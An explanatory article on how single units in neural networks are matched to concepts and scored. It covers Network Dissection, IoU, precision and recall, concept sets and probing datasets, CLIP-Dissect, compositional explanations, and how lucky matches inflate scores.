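# Measuring whether a neural unit is interpretable: concept sets, thresholds and scoring metrics

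## How a unit is matched to a concept and scored

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing a very large number of intermediate values. Training sets the parameters that produce these values, and no programmer assigns the values a meaning. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks work inside, often study the values one at a time. They find which inputs raise a value, label it with a word or phrase ("dog", "brick", "French text"), and score how well the label fits. They use these scores as evidence that parts of a network are interpretable, and sometimes to rank whole networks.

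### Units, activations and concepts

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number, called its activation, for each input or each position within the input. The simplest unit is a single artificial neuron, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also uses the word for a channel of an image network, a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary.

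In a language model, the positions are tokens, the words and word fragments in its input. In a convolutional network, the standard image model when this line of work began, a unit is a small filter that the network slides across the image. Each unit therefore produces a grid of activations for each image, called its activation map.

To learn what a unit responds to, researchers run a collection of inputs, the probing dataset, through the network and record the unit's activations. They also need a concept set, which lists the labels a unit may receive, and concept labels, which record whether a concept is present in a given input, pixel or token. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats the unit and the concept as functions of the same input x. The unit's activation is f(x), a real number, and c(x) is the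 probability, between 0 and 1, that the concept is present. A person's yes-or-no label gives a c(x) of 0 or 1, while a model may give a value such as 0.7. Matching a unit to a concept then means comparing f and c on the probing dataset.

### Network Dissection

At first, people matched units to concepts by hand. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look at the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit. The workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours up to whole scenes. To check quality, the researchers added three images that did not belong and rejected any submission that failed to flag them. A unit's score was the share of images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units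 in each layer scored above 75%, and the researchers used only those units when they counted the kinds of concept in each layer.

That procedure requires paying workers to describe every unit, and networks were growing fast. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) began the practice of scoring units automatically by replacing the workers' free descriptions with a fixed list of concepts and a formula. It treats each unit as a crude program for outlining one concept in a picture, and finds which concept the unit outlines best.

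1. Run every image of the probing dataset through the network and record each unit's activation map. The dataset, called Broden, consists of images in which most concepts carry pixel-by-pixel outlines.
2. For each unit, find the activation threshold: the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all grid positions in all images. Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations gains no advantage.
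3. Scale the activation map up to the size of the image. The map is coarse (13 by 13 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier), so the procedure fills in the values between grid points by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest neighbours.
4. Turn the enlarged map into a binary mask: 1 where the activation reaches the threshold, 0 elsewhere.
5. Compare the mask with the outlines of each of 1,197 concepts, and compute the intersection over union, or IoU, over the whole dataset.
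6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label. That highest value is the unit's best-match score.
7. Call the unit a detector of the concept if the score exceeds 0.04, the acceptance threshold.
8. For a layer, count how many different concepts have at least one detector. Ten units that all detect dogs add one to this count, the number of "unique detectors".

With M(x) for the unit's mask on image x and L(x) for the concept's outline on the same image, the score in step 5 is

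IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where the bars count pixels and each sum runs over images. The procedure adds up pixels first and divides once at the end, and this order matters. Suppose a unit and the concept "lamp" coincide exactly on 10 pixels of one image, and on a second image the unit lights up 90 pixels of bare wall. The average of the two per-image scores is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, but the dataset-wide IoU is 10/100 = 0.1.

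The sums also exclude images that have no label in the concept's category. Not every image in Broden is labelled for every category, and in an image that nobody annotated for texture, every active pixel would appear to be an error for the concept "striped".

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They changed several settings: the top 1% of activations counted as active, the list held 1,825 concepts, and a separate image-segmentation model drew the outlines. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, they found detectors for 93 distinct concepts: 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 was labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09, although the network's training labels name only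 scenes, such as "airfield", and not the airplanes in them.

### Four counts and three scores

Nothing in the comparison depends on pixels. Write the unit's activations on all items of the probing dataset as one long vector, and the concept labels for the same items as another. The items can be pixels, whole images, tokens or sentences. A score is then a function of the two vectors, and Oikarinen and colleagues show that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, which look very unlike one another, fit this form. Labelling a unit adds a search on top of the score. In the notation of Yan and colleagues, the chosen label is

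ĉ = arg max over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

that is, the concept in the set C whose similarity to the unit f is greatest on the probing dataset D. Network Dissection is the case in which sim is IoU and the items are pixels.

When both vectors are binary, each item falls into one of four groups: the unit is active and the concept is present ("both"), the unit is active but the concept is absent ("only unit"), the concept is present but the unit is inactive ("only concept"), or neither. Three scores are calculated from the sizes of these groups.

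- IoU = both / (both + only unit + only concept)
- Recall = both / (both + only unit), the share of the unit's active items that contain the concept
- Precision = both / (both + only concept), the share of the concept's items on which the unit is active

None of them includes the "neither" group. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on only the first three.

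| Label | Both | Only unit | Only concept | Neither | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A little algebra ties the three together. Dividing the denominator of IoU by "both" gives

1/IoU = 1/recall + 1/precision − 1

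so IoU can never be higher than the lower of the other two, and it equals the lower one only when the other is perfect. Take the airplane unit. An IoU of 0.09 means that 1/recall and 1/precision add up to about 12.1. If the two happened to be equal, each would be near 0.17: about one active pixel in six would lie on an airplane, and the unit would cover about one airplane pixel in six.

The same unit does well at a coarser task. Bau and colleagues took its peak activation on each image and used a single cut-off to separate the two airplane classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from its other object classes. The unit reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detecting an airplane somewhere in a picture is much easier than tracing its outline, so interpreting a score requires knowing what it counts, such as images or pixels.

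### Why recall and precision change places

What some papers call recall, others call precision. Both terms come from evaluating classifiers, where predictions are compared with the truth. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier predicts, and precision is the share of predicted cases that are true. When a unit is matched to a concept, either one can be treated as the truth.

One can treat the activations as the truth and the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Oikarinen and colleagues call this simulation, and it yields the definitions given above. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the same terms when testing explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. For example, the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" predicts that the neuron is active on "2001" and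 inactive on "pizza". Precision falls if the neuron is inactive on "2001", and recall falls if it is active on "pizza".

One can also treat the concept as the truth and the unit as a classifier for it. The "only unit" items, which were misses under simulation, are now false alarms, and recall and precision swap names. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. If they look for a neuron for French text and find one with high precision and low recall, they suspect that it stands for something narrower, perhaps French nouns. Under the simulation naming, the same neuron has high recall and low precision. The 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues also uses the classifier naming. In an illustration from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), 50 of a unit's 60 top images show lamps, so its "precision"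 is 0.83.

Yan and colleagues define precision and recall the opposite way from their earlier 2025 paper, and they describe the 2014 measure once as precision and once as recall. The choice of convention doesn't affect IoU, which treats unit and concept alike. From here on, recall means the share of the unit's active items that contain the concept, and precision means the share of the concept's items on which the unit is active, whatever a given paper calls them.

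### Four claims behind one number

A sentence like "unit 150 detects airplanes" can carry four claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the label fits the unit. It covers one unit, one label, one dataset and one formula. It can hold for several labels at once, and it can fail under a different formula. Gale and colleagues compared several measures on some 5,000 AlexNet units and found that even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high rate of false alarms, or both. They saw the same in units that Network Dissection had marked as detectors in two other networks, and concluded that such units should not be called "object detectors". Their test used whole images, so it does not contradict the pixel scores, but it does show that calling a unit a "detector" claims much more than an IoU above 0.04.

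A unit's best label is only the highest-scoring one in the concept set, and it may still fit the unit poorly. For example, Bau and colleagues' procedure assigned "crosswalk" to an AlexNet unit that human annotators had labeled "horizontal lines".

A stronger claim is that the unit is interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the method, defines interpretability as the degree of alignment with human-interpretable concepts, so a unit with a high best-match score counts as interpretable. But human judgements suggest that people can make sense of a unit even when the procedure finds no good label for it. In AlexNet's first layer, people had found valid descriptions for 57 of 96 units. Raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions of those units, but only 37% of the labels from Network Dissection. In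 the fifth layer, the figures were 91% and 71%.

A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated concepts, may also pass wrongly because one label matches one of those concepts well enough. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues more generally that scoring an explanation measures a unit's interpretability only indirectly, because choices made while writing the explanation affect the score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard interpretability metrics for sparse autoencoders do not correlate with one another in vision models, so the choice of metric matters too.

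The last kind of claim is that one layer or network is more interpretable than another. The best evidence that the number of unique detectors measures a real property comes from a controlled comparison in which Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation that the next layer can exactly undo, so the network's output stays the same, yet the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Comparisons between architectures lack that control because layers differ in size. In the journal version, ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG ranks first when Zhou and colleagues divide by the number of units. They prefer the plain count because they think it better measures how many concepts a network covers, but they concede that it may favour large networks.

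### The choices the procedure needs

To score a unit, researchers must decide which inputs to use, which labels to allow, who marks the concepts, when the unit counts as active, which formula compares its activity with the marked concepts, what score passes, and how to summarize results across many units. Four of the studies above made the following choices.

| Choice | Zhou and colleagues, 2014 | Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Bau and colleagues, 2020 | Huang and colleagues, 2023 |
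|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | each unit's 60 top images | Broden images | held-out scene images | sentences chosen for each explanation |
| Labels allowed | any phrase | 1,197 concepts | 1,825 concepts | free text from GPT-4 |
| Who marks the concept | paid workers | mostly human annotators | a segmentation model | GPT-3.5, with manual checks |
| Unit counts as active | in its top 60 images | in its top 0.5% of activations | in its top 1% of activations | when its activation is above zero |
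| Formula | recall | IoU | IoU | recall, precision and their harmonic mean |
| Score that passes | above 75% | above 0.04 | at least 0.04 | none set |
| Summary over units | average score, and passing units by type of concept | number of distinct concepts | number of distinct concepts by type | average over 300 explanations |

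## Which concepts and which data the unit is tested on

A unit may have a low best-match score because it responds to no concept that people have. It may also score low because the concept it responds to is missing from the concept set, rarely appears in the images, or was badly labeled by the annotators.

### A unit for wet road

Suppose a unit is active only on wet road, and the concept set contains only "road" and "water". The probing dataset has 200,000 pixels, and the top 0.5% of activations count as active, which gives 1,000 active pixels. Road covers 40,000 pixels, of which exactly 1,000 are wet. The annotators labelled wet road as "road" and used "water" only for rivers and lakes. The unit's IoU is therefore 1,000/40,000 = 0.025 with "road" and 0 with "water". Network Dissection requires an IoU above 0.04, so it would not count the unit as a detector of either concept. If "wet road"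 were added to the concept set, the unit's IoU with that concept would be 1.

Here are four ways to fail the same test, with the counts behind each score:

| Situation | Best label | Both | Only unit | Only concept | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit is active at random | road | 200 | 800 | 39,800 | 0.005 |
| The list lacks "wet road" | road | 1,000 | 0 | 39,000 | 0.025 |
| The list has "wet road", but only 30 pixels show it | wet road | 30 | 970 | 0 | 0.03 |
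| The list has "wet road", but annotators marked only 30 of its 1,000 pixels | wet road | 30 | 970 | 0 | 0.03 |

When wet road is rare, the unit still has 1,000 active pixels, because the activation threshold is set so that a fixed share of all pixels is active. If only 30 of the active pixels fall on wet road, the other 970 fall on whatever activates the unit next most strongly.

The share of a unit's active pixels that lie on the concept, called recall above, would separate the random unit (200/1,000) from the wet-road unit, whose label is missing (1,000/1,000). But rarity and bad labelling give identical counts, and only someone who looks at the images can tell them apart. A missing label requires a longer concept list, a rare concept requires more images, and bad labels require new annotation. None of these changes helps with a unit that matches no human concept.

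### What Broden contains

Bau and colleagues built Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, from five existing collections. The scenes, objects and parts come from ADE, more objects from Pascal-Context, more parts from Pascal-Part, materials from OpenSurfaces, and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. Every pixel is also labelled with one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Classes | Average images per class |
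|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 |
| object | 584 | 491 |
| part | 234 | 854 |
| material | 32 | 1,703 |
| texture | 47 | 140 |
| colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The classes add up to 1,376, which is more than the 1,197 concepts that the method tests each unit on.

The researchers combined the collections by merging labels that share a synonym, so each class corresponds to an English word. They ignored 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped distinctions of position, such as "left" and "top". They kept only labels with at least 10 images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

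These decisions limit what a unit can be found to detect. A unit that responds only to left legs can at best be labeled "leg". None of the six categories is meant for actions or an object's condition, so the closest Broden label for wet road is probably "road". Scene and texture labels cover whole images, so a unit that is active only on the stove in each kitchen overlaps poorly with "kitchen", however reliably it responds. Scene classes average 38 images each, so a few unusual photographs can change a score.

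Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set", and that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will not score well. This probably happened in AlexNet's first layer, where raters accepted far fewer of the method's labels than of the human descriptions. They attribute the gap to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures are enough to match good interpretations for only a minority of the units.

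Some of the remaining low scores may come from units that follow no human concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) thinks it likely that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. A network that separates sweaters from shoes might rely on pleats, as people do, or on a fine texture that predicts sweaters well but people ignore. His main evidence is that noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, so the classifier must rely on something that people don't. Adding words to the list would not identify such a feature, because someone would first have to supply labelled examples of it.

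This is a good reason to expect non-human features somewhere in a network, but the panda result concerns the output of the whole classifier and does not show that any particular low-scoring unit responds to such a feature. Many units match no concept in the dataset, and Freiesleben also points out that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

### The same units with different images

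Even with a sensible list of concepts, a unit's label can change with the images used to test it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). The original method pools both datasets as part of Broden.

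In the network's penultimate layer, 123 units reached the acceptance threshold on both datasets. The paper's appendix counts 69 of them as having very different labels in the two runs (the main text gives 60). Some examples:

| Unit | ADE20k label and IoU | Pascal label and IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 37 | boat, 0.043 | boat, 0.213 |
| 435 | runway, 0.071 | airplane, 0.189 |
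| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV monitor, 0.086 |

The researchers treat the labels for units 9 and 435 as the same or similar, and those for the last three units as very different. Unit 37 has the same label with each dataset, but its score differs fivefold between them, and the unit barely passes the threshold with ADE20k.

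A polysemantic unit could produce this result without either label being wrong. If unit 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, its label from each dataset might be whichever concept appears there more often. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that both concepts exceeded an IoU of 0.04 for only 7 of the 69 units. That count is best read as a minimum, because if ADE20k contains few horses, "horse" will score low there even for a unit that responds to horses.

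They suspect the make-up of the datasets is responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pictures of the same kind of place also differ. A Pascal "bedroom" tends to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k shows the whole room.

The researchers measured how close each dataset is to the network's training data by retraining the last layer on the probing images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. The closer match favours trusting the ADE20k labels. But Pascal gives the higher IoU in five of the six rows above, so choosing the label with the higher score would often mean choosing the less suitable dataset.

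The problem also affects methods that don't use IoU or single units. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the comparison for 32 fairly common concepts with TCAV, a method that looks for a concept's direction in a layer by training a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it. On average the classifiers separated the images well, with an area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two datasets gave very different directions for the same concept. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged below 0.1. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

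This comparison needs care because a layer with hundreds of units usually has many directions that separate the same images. Learning two directions from two halves of a single dataset would show how much of the disagreement is due to the change of images. Still, presenting one such direction as *the* network's direction for "rock" is a problem.

The same paper also questions whether the listed concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are used to explain. Explaining the prediction "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" makes most sense if "toilet" is easier to learn. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the features of an ImageNet network and compared how well they ranked images for concepts and for scene classes, after adjusting for how common each was. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider on a dataset of bird photographs,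 with scores of 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The top five concepts in one method's explanation of "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to learn than "bathroom".

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only easily learned concepts. A low score can mean that the features hold little information about a concept, but a classifier may also fail for lack of examples, and some concepts had barely more than 10 example images. The narrower lesson for unit labels is that if a layer's features barely distinguish a concept, a unit's match with that concept may come from something that tends to appear alongside it.

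Finally, they studied how many concepts people can handle. The 125 participants, recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, marked which concepts were present in a photograph and then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted.

| Explanation shown | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
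| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example images only | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People who saw only example images guessed nearly as well, and faster. When participants chose a preferred number of concepts, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% picked 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32 and contrast it with the 1,197 concepts of Network Dissection. That contrast is a little unfair, because the limit applies to how many concepts an explanation should show at once, whereas Network Dissection searches a long list but shows the reader only one label per unit.

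### One unit in four text collections

In language models, too, a unit's meaning can seem to depend on which text it is tested on. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT, which turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a unit and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

Each of three text collections, used alone, would have suggested a different, clear interpretation of unit 221. In Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

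To see how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two drawn from Wikipedia, and the novels. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether it came from a unit, a random direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. Across the four collections, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

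Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can identify which collection a sentence comes from with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten are often neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the unit follows that topic. Third, some annotators are quick to see patterns. One found an average of 1.6 per direction, while another found 0.56.

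Outliers explain only part of the result. Among the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest account for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persists when these sentences are removed.

They also found signs that some meaning carries over between collections. They split each collection into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five groups can fall in 5! = 120 orders, two of which are steady, so the chance rate for one collection is 2/120, or 1.7%. In a single collection, between 23% and 30% of unit–word pairs passed. In all four, 1.9% passed, which is far above chance because a steady trend would almost never appear in all four by chance. So some directions track the same words across all four collections, but a reader who sees only the ten top sentences would have trouble noticing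 them.

The 82% figure for random directions seems to conflict with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, in which mixing the units removed 80% of the unique detectors. The two studies used different networks, inputs and labeling rules. Bau and colleagues allowed only concepts from a fixed list and required overlap across a whole dataset. The BERT annotators could name any pattern they saw in ten sentences, a rule loose enough to make almost any direction look interpretable.

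Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend several datasets. A dataset resembling the training data would not have been enough for BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, because sentences from those two sources gave different patterns.

### Labels from an image-text model

To add a concept to Broden, someone must outline it in the images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two vectors, which are more similar the better the text fits the image. It can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image, so nobody needs to label the probing dataset.

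The method has three steps.

1. Compute a table P with one row per image and one column per word. Each entry is the inner product of the image's vector and the word's vector, P(i, j) = I(i) · T(j).
2. Record the unit's activation on every image, averaged over the activation map.
3. Give the unit the word whose column is most similar to its activations.

Similarity can mean several things here. The measure that worked best builds on

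score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where B is the set of images that activate the unit most, p(t | B) is CLIP's estimate that the word t fits all of them, and p(t) estimates how well it fits the top images of the layer's units in general. Subtracting the second term, with a weight λ, holds back words that fit almost anything. The final version gives each of the top 100 images a weight, falling slightly from 0.998 for the first to 0.97 for the hundredth, and ignores all the others.

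Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one class and the class name is the correct label. They used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each label was to the class name, with 1 for an exact match. Network Dissection, using Broden, scored 0.30.

| Concept set | Probing images | Similarity to the right name |
|---|---|---|
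| Broden's concepts | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 3,000 words | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | ImageNet | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 20,000 words | Broden | 0.39 |
| 20,000 words | CIFAR-100 | 0.37 |

Both the list and the images matter, but having the right names on the list matters most. Expanding the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words adds 0.11, and swapping in the actual class names adds another 0.45. A longer list also gives every unit more chances of a good match by luck, and this test doesn't measure that effect.

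CLIP-Dissect can name concepts that do not appear in the images it uses. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, has no pictures of dogs or birds. Using only those images, the method gave the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird units. Network Dissection cannot do this, because IoU is 0 for a concept that no image contains. CLIP-Dissect identified two species of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because a heron unit is slightly active on the same pictures that CLIP finds slightly heron-like. A label can therefore name something on which nobody has observed the unit's activation.

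Relying on CLIP adds a new source of error, since CLIP's mistakes become mistakes about the unit. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "underwater" when it probably responds to blue (human annotators had made the same mistake), and another "zebra" when it probably responds to stripes. It completely missed a third, which is active on white backgrounds. Each label names something that tends to accompany the pattern, and averaging over the activation map makes this problem worse by discarding where in the image the unit is active. Oikarinen and Weng also warn that the method may fail in domains where CLIP performs poorly, such as astronomical images.

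Units in hidden layers have no correct answers to check their labels against, so people have to judge the labels. Two evaluators compared the labels of 500 random units with each unit's ten top images, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The average was 0.655. In a larger crowdsourced study, raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5 and randomly chosen words 2.61. The labels clearly did better than chance, though raters also scored the random words fairly high.

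Some units have no good label even when there are 20,000 words to choose from. One early unit was labeled "music", which seems wrong, but human annotators could not find a clear concept for it either. Such units are more likely to match no human concept than units that only failed to match one on Broden's list.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses outlines of concepts in images, which CLIP-Dissect does not. The user types a list of concepts, and a segmentation model assigns each pixel to the best-fitting concept on the list. The method then searches for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that has the highest IoU with the unit. Someone who suspects that a unit detects wet roads can add "wet road" to the list and rerun the comparison without hiring an annotator.

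On 512 units of a scene network, the segmentation model's outlines gave about the same IoU as human ones. For the highest range of activations, the average was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones, and for the lowest range it was 0.212 and 0.219. This doesn't show that the model's outlines are correct, because a unit that responds to water may also respond to wet road that the model has wrongly labeled as water.

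*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept list that starts with ImageNet class names and can grow during the search. A language model receives the best-scoring labels so far and proposes a new one. An image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader label that covers the top three. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the last step proposed "physical exercise". The paper reports that, on average, about a quarter of the concepts found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

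The evidence for these labels is mixed. On a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.97 on a benchmark that tests each label with generated images, compared with 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect. But when another image-text model estimated how well each label fitted each image, the correlation between its estimates and the unit's activation was only about 0.06. A unit can be very active on generated images of "weightlifting" even if most of its activity has little to do with weightlifting.

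### Dog, animal or terrier

With a larger vocabulary, more labels partly match the same unit. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the images that show a dog. The probing dataset has 2,000 images of animals, including 500 of dogs, and 100 of the dogs are terriers. The unit's IoU is 1 with "dog", 500/2,000 = 0.25 with "animal", and 100/500 = 0.2 with "terrier". All three scores are well above the 0.04 threshold.

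If the list lacks "dog", the unit becomes an "animal" detector. Now change the dataset so that 300 of the 500 dogs are terriers. The IoU with "terrier" rises to 0.6, and the same unit becomes a "terrier" detector. Neither the unit nor the list has changed. When one concept lies wholly inside another, their IoU is simply the smaller one's share of the larger, so the relative frequencies in the probing dataset decide which wrong level wins. (The scoring formula can also lean towards broad or narrow labels.)

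This complicates the comparisons above, because the number of disagreements depends on how closely two labels must match to count as agreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged "plant" and "potted plant" close enough, and other units in their data received "sea" from one dataset and "water" from the other.

Open vocabularies let users control the level of the concepts, but someone still has to choose it. A segmentation model that gives each pixel one label cannot mark the same pixel as both "dog" and "terrier". La Rosa and Gilpin therefore let the user put different levels, such as whole objects and their parts, in separate lists, and the search keeps whichever level overlaps best with the unit. The final step in LINE instead always proposes a broader concept.

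A probing dataset needs pictures of animals other than dogs to show whether "dog" or "animal" better describes a unit, and pictures of dogs other than terriers to show whether "dog" or "terrier" does. If every animal in the dataset is a dog, accurate labels for "dog" and "animal" mark exactly the same images, so any formula that compares activations with those labels gives both concepts the same score.

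## What happens to the best score when more labels are allowed

A unit's best-match score is a maximum over the concept set, and a maximum cannot fall when the set grows. If a list C′ contains every label in C and some others besides, then

max over c in C′ of sim(f, c; D) ≥ max over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

because the old winner is still on the new list. The unit f and the probing dataset D are the same on both sides, so the score can rise without any change in the network. This holds for IoU and for any other scoring formula. With a fixed acceptance threshold, lengthening the list can turn a unit into a detector but can never disqualify one.

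### Lucky matches

A new label may win because it describes the unit better, as "wet road" did, or because it happens to coincide with the unit's activity on the images at hand. To see how much luck can contribute, suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 images and a unit is active on a random 50 of them. Every label in the list also marks 50 images, which have nothing to do with the unit or with the other labels. The median results are:

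| Labels tried | Images the best label shares with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.064 |
| 1,197 | 8 | 0.087 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.111 |

With 1,197 labels to choose from, a unit that detects nothing scores more than twice Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. The small dataset exaggerates the problem, though. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the best of 1,197 labels typically scores about 0.031, only slightly above the 0.026 expected for a single label.

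Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake on a BERT model with random weights. It tests many directions in the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, and some correlate with the reviewer's opinion at the usual 5% significance level.

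A correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations. It would not help where a random network gives results well above chance, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and comparing the two. For unit labels, that means searching the same concept set for both networks. The rotated AlexNet layer described earlier is one such comparison, and its random mixtures still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original units.

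### Formulas made of concepts

More images reduce the effect of luck, but a more flexible label keeps its advantage however large the dataset is. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced Network Dissection's single concepts with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They could not test every formula, so they used beam search, which extends only a few promising candidates at a time:

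1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every concept in the list with AND, OR or AND NOT, and compute the IoU of each new formula.
3. Keep the ten best new formulas and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length.

The formula with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. The best IoU cannot drop as the maximum length grows, because the formulas of up to ten terms include all those of up to three. Even if a search had to use all ten terms, it could pad a short formula with terms that don't change which pixels it marks. For example, "bullring AND NOT refrigerator" marks the same pixels as "bullring" in any dataset where the two never overlap.

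Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 concepts. The average best IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten concepts, a 68% gain, and levelled off after that.

Unit 106 gained much more than the average. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) gives IoUs of 0.049, 0.121, 0.157 and 0.169 for successively longer formulas. Network Dissection labels the unit "bullring". The ten-term formula joins "bullring" to "pitch", "volleyball court", "batters box", "baseball stadium", "baseball field", "tennis court" and "badminton court" with OR, then excludes "football field" and "railing". The unit responds to most sports fields, for which the concept list has no single word.

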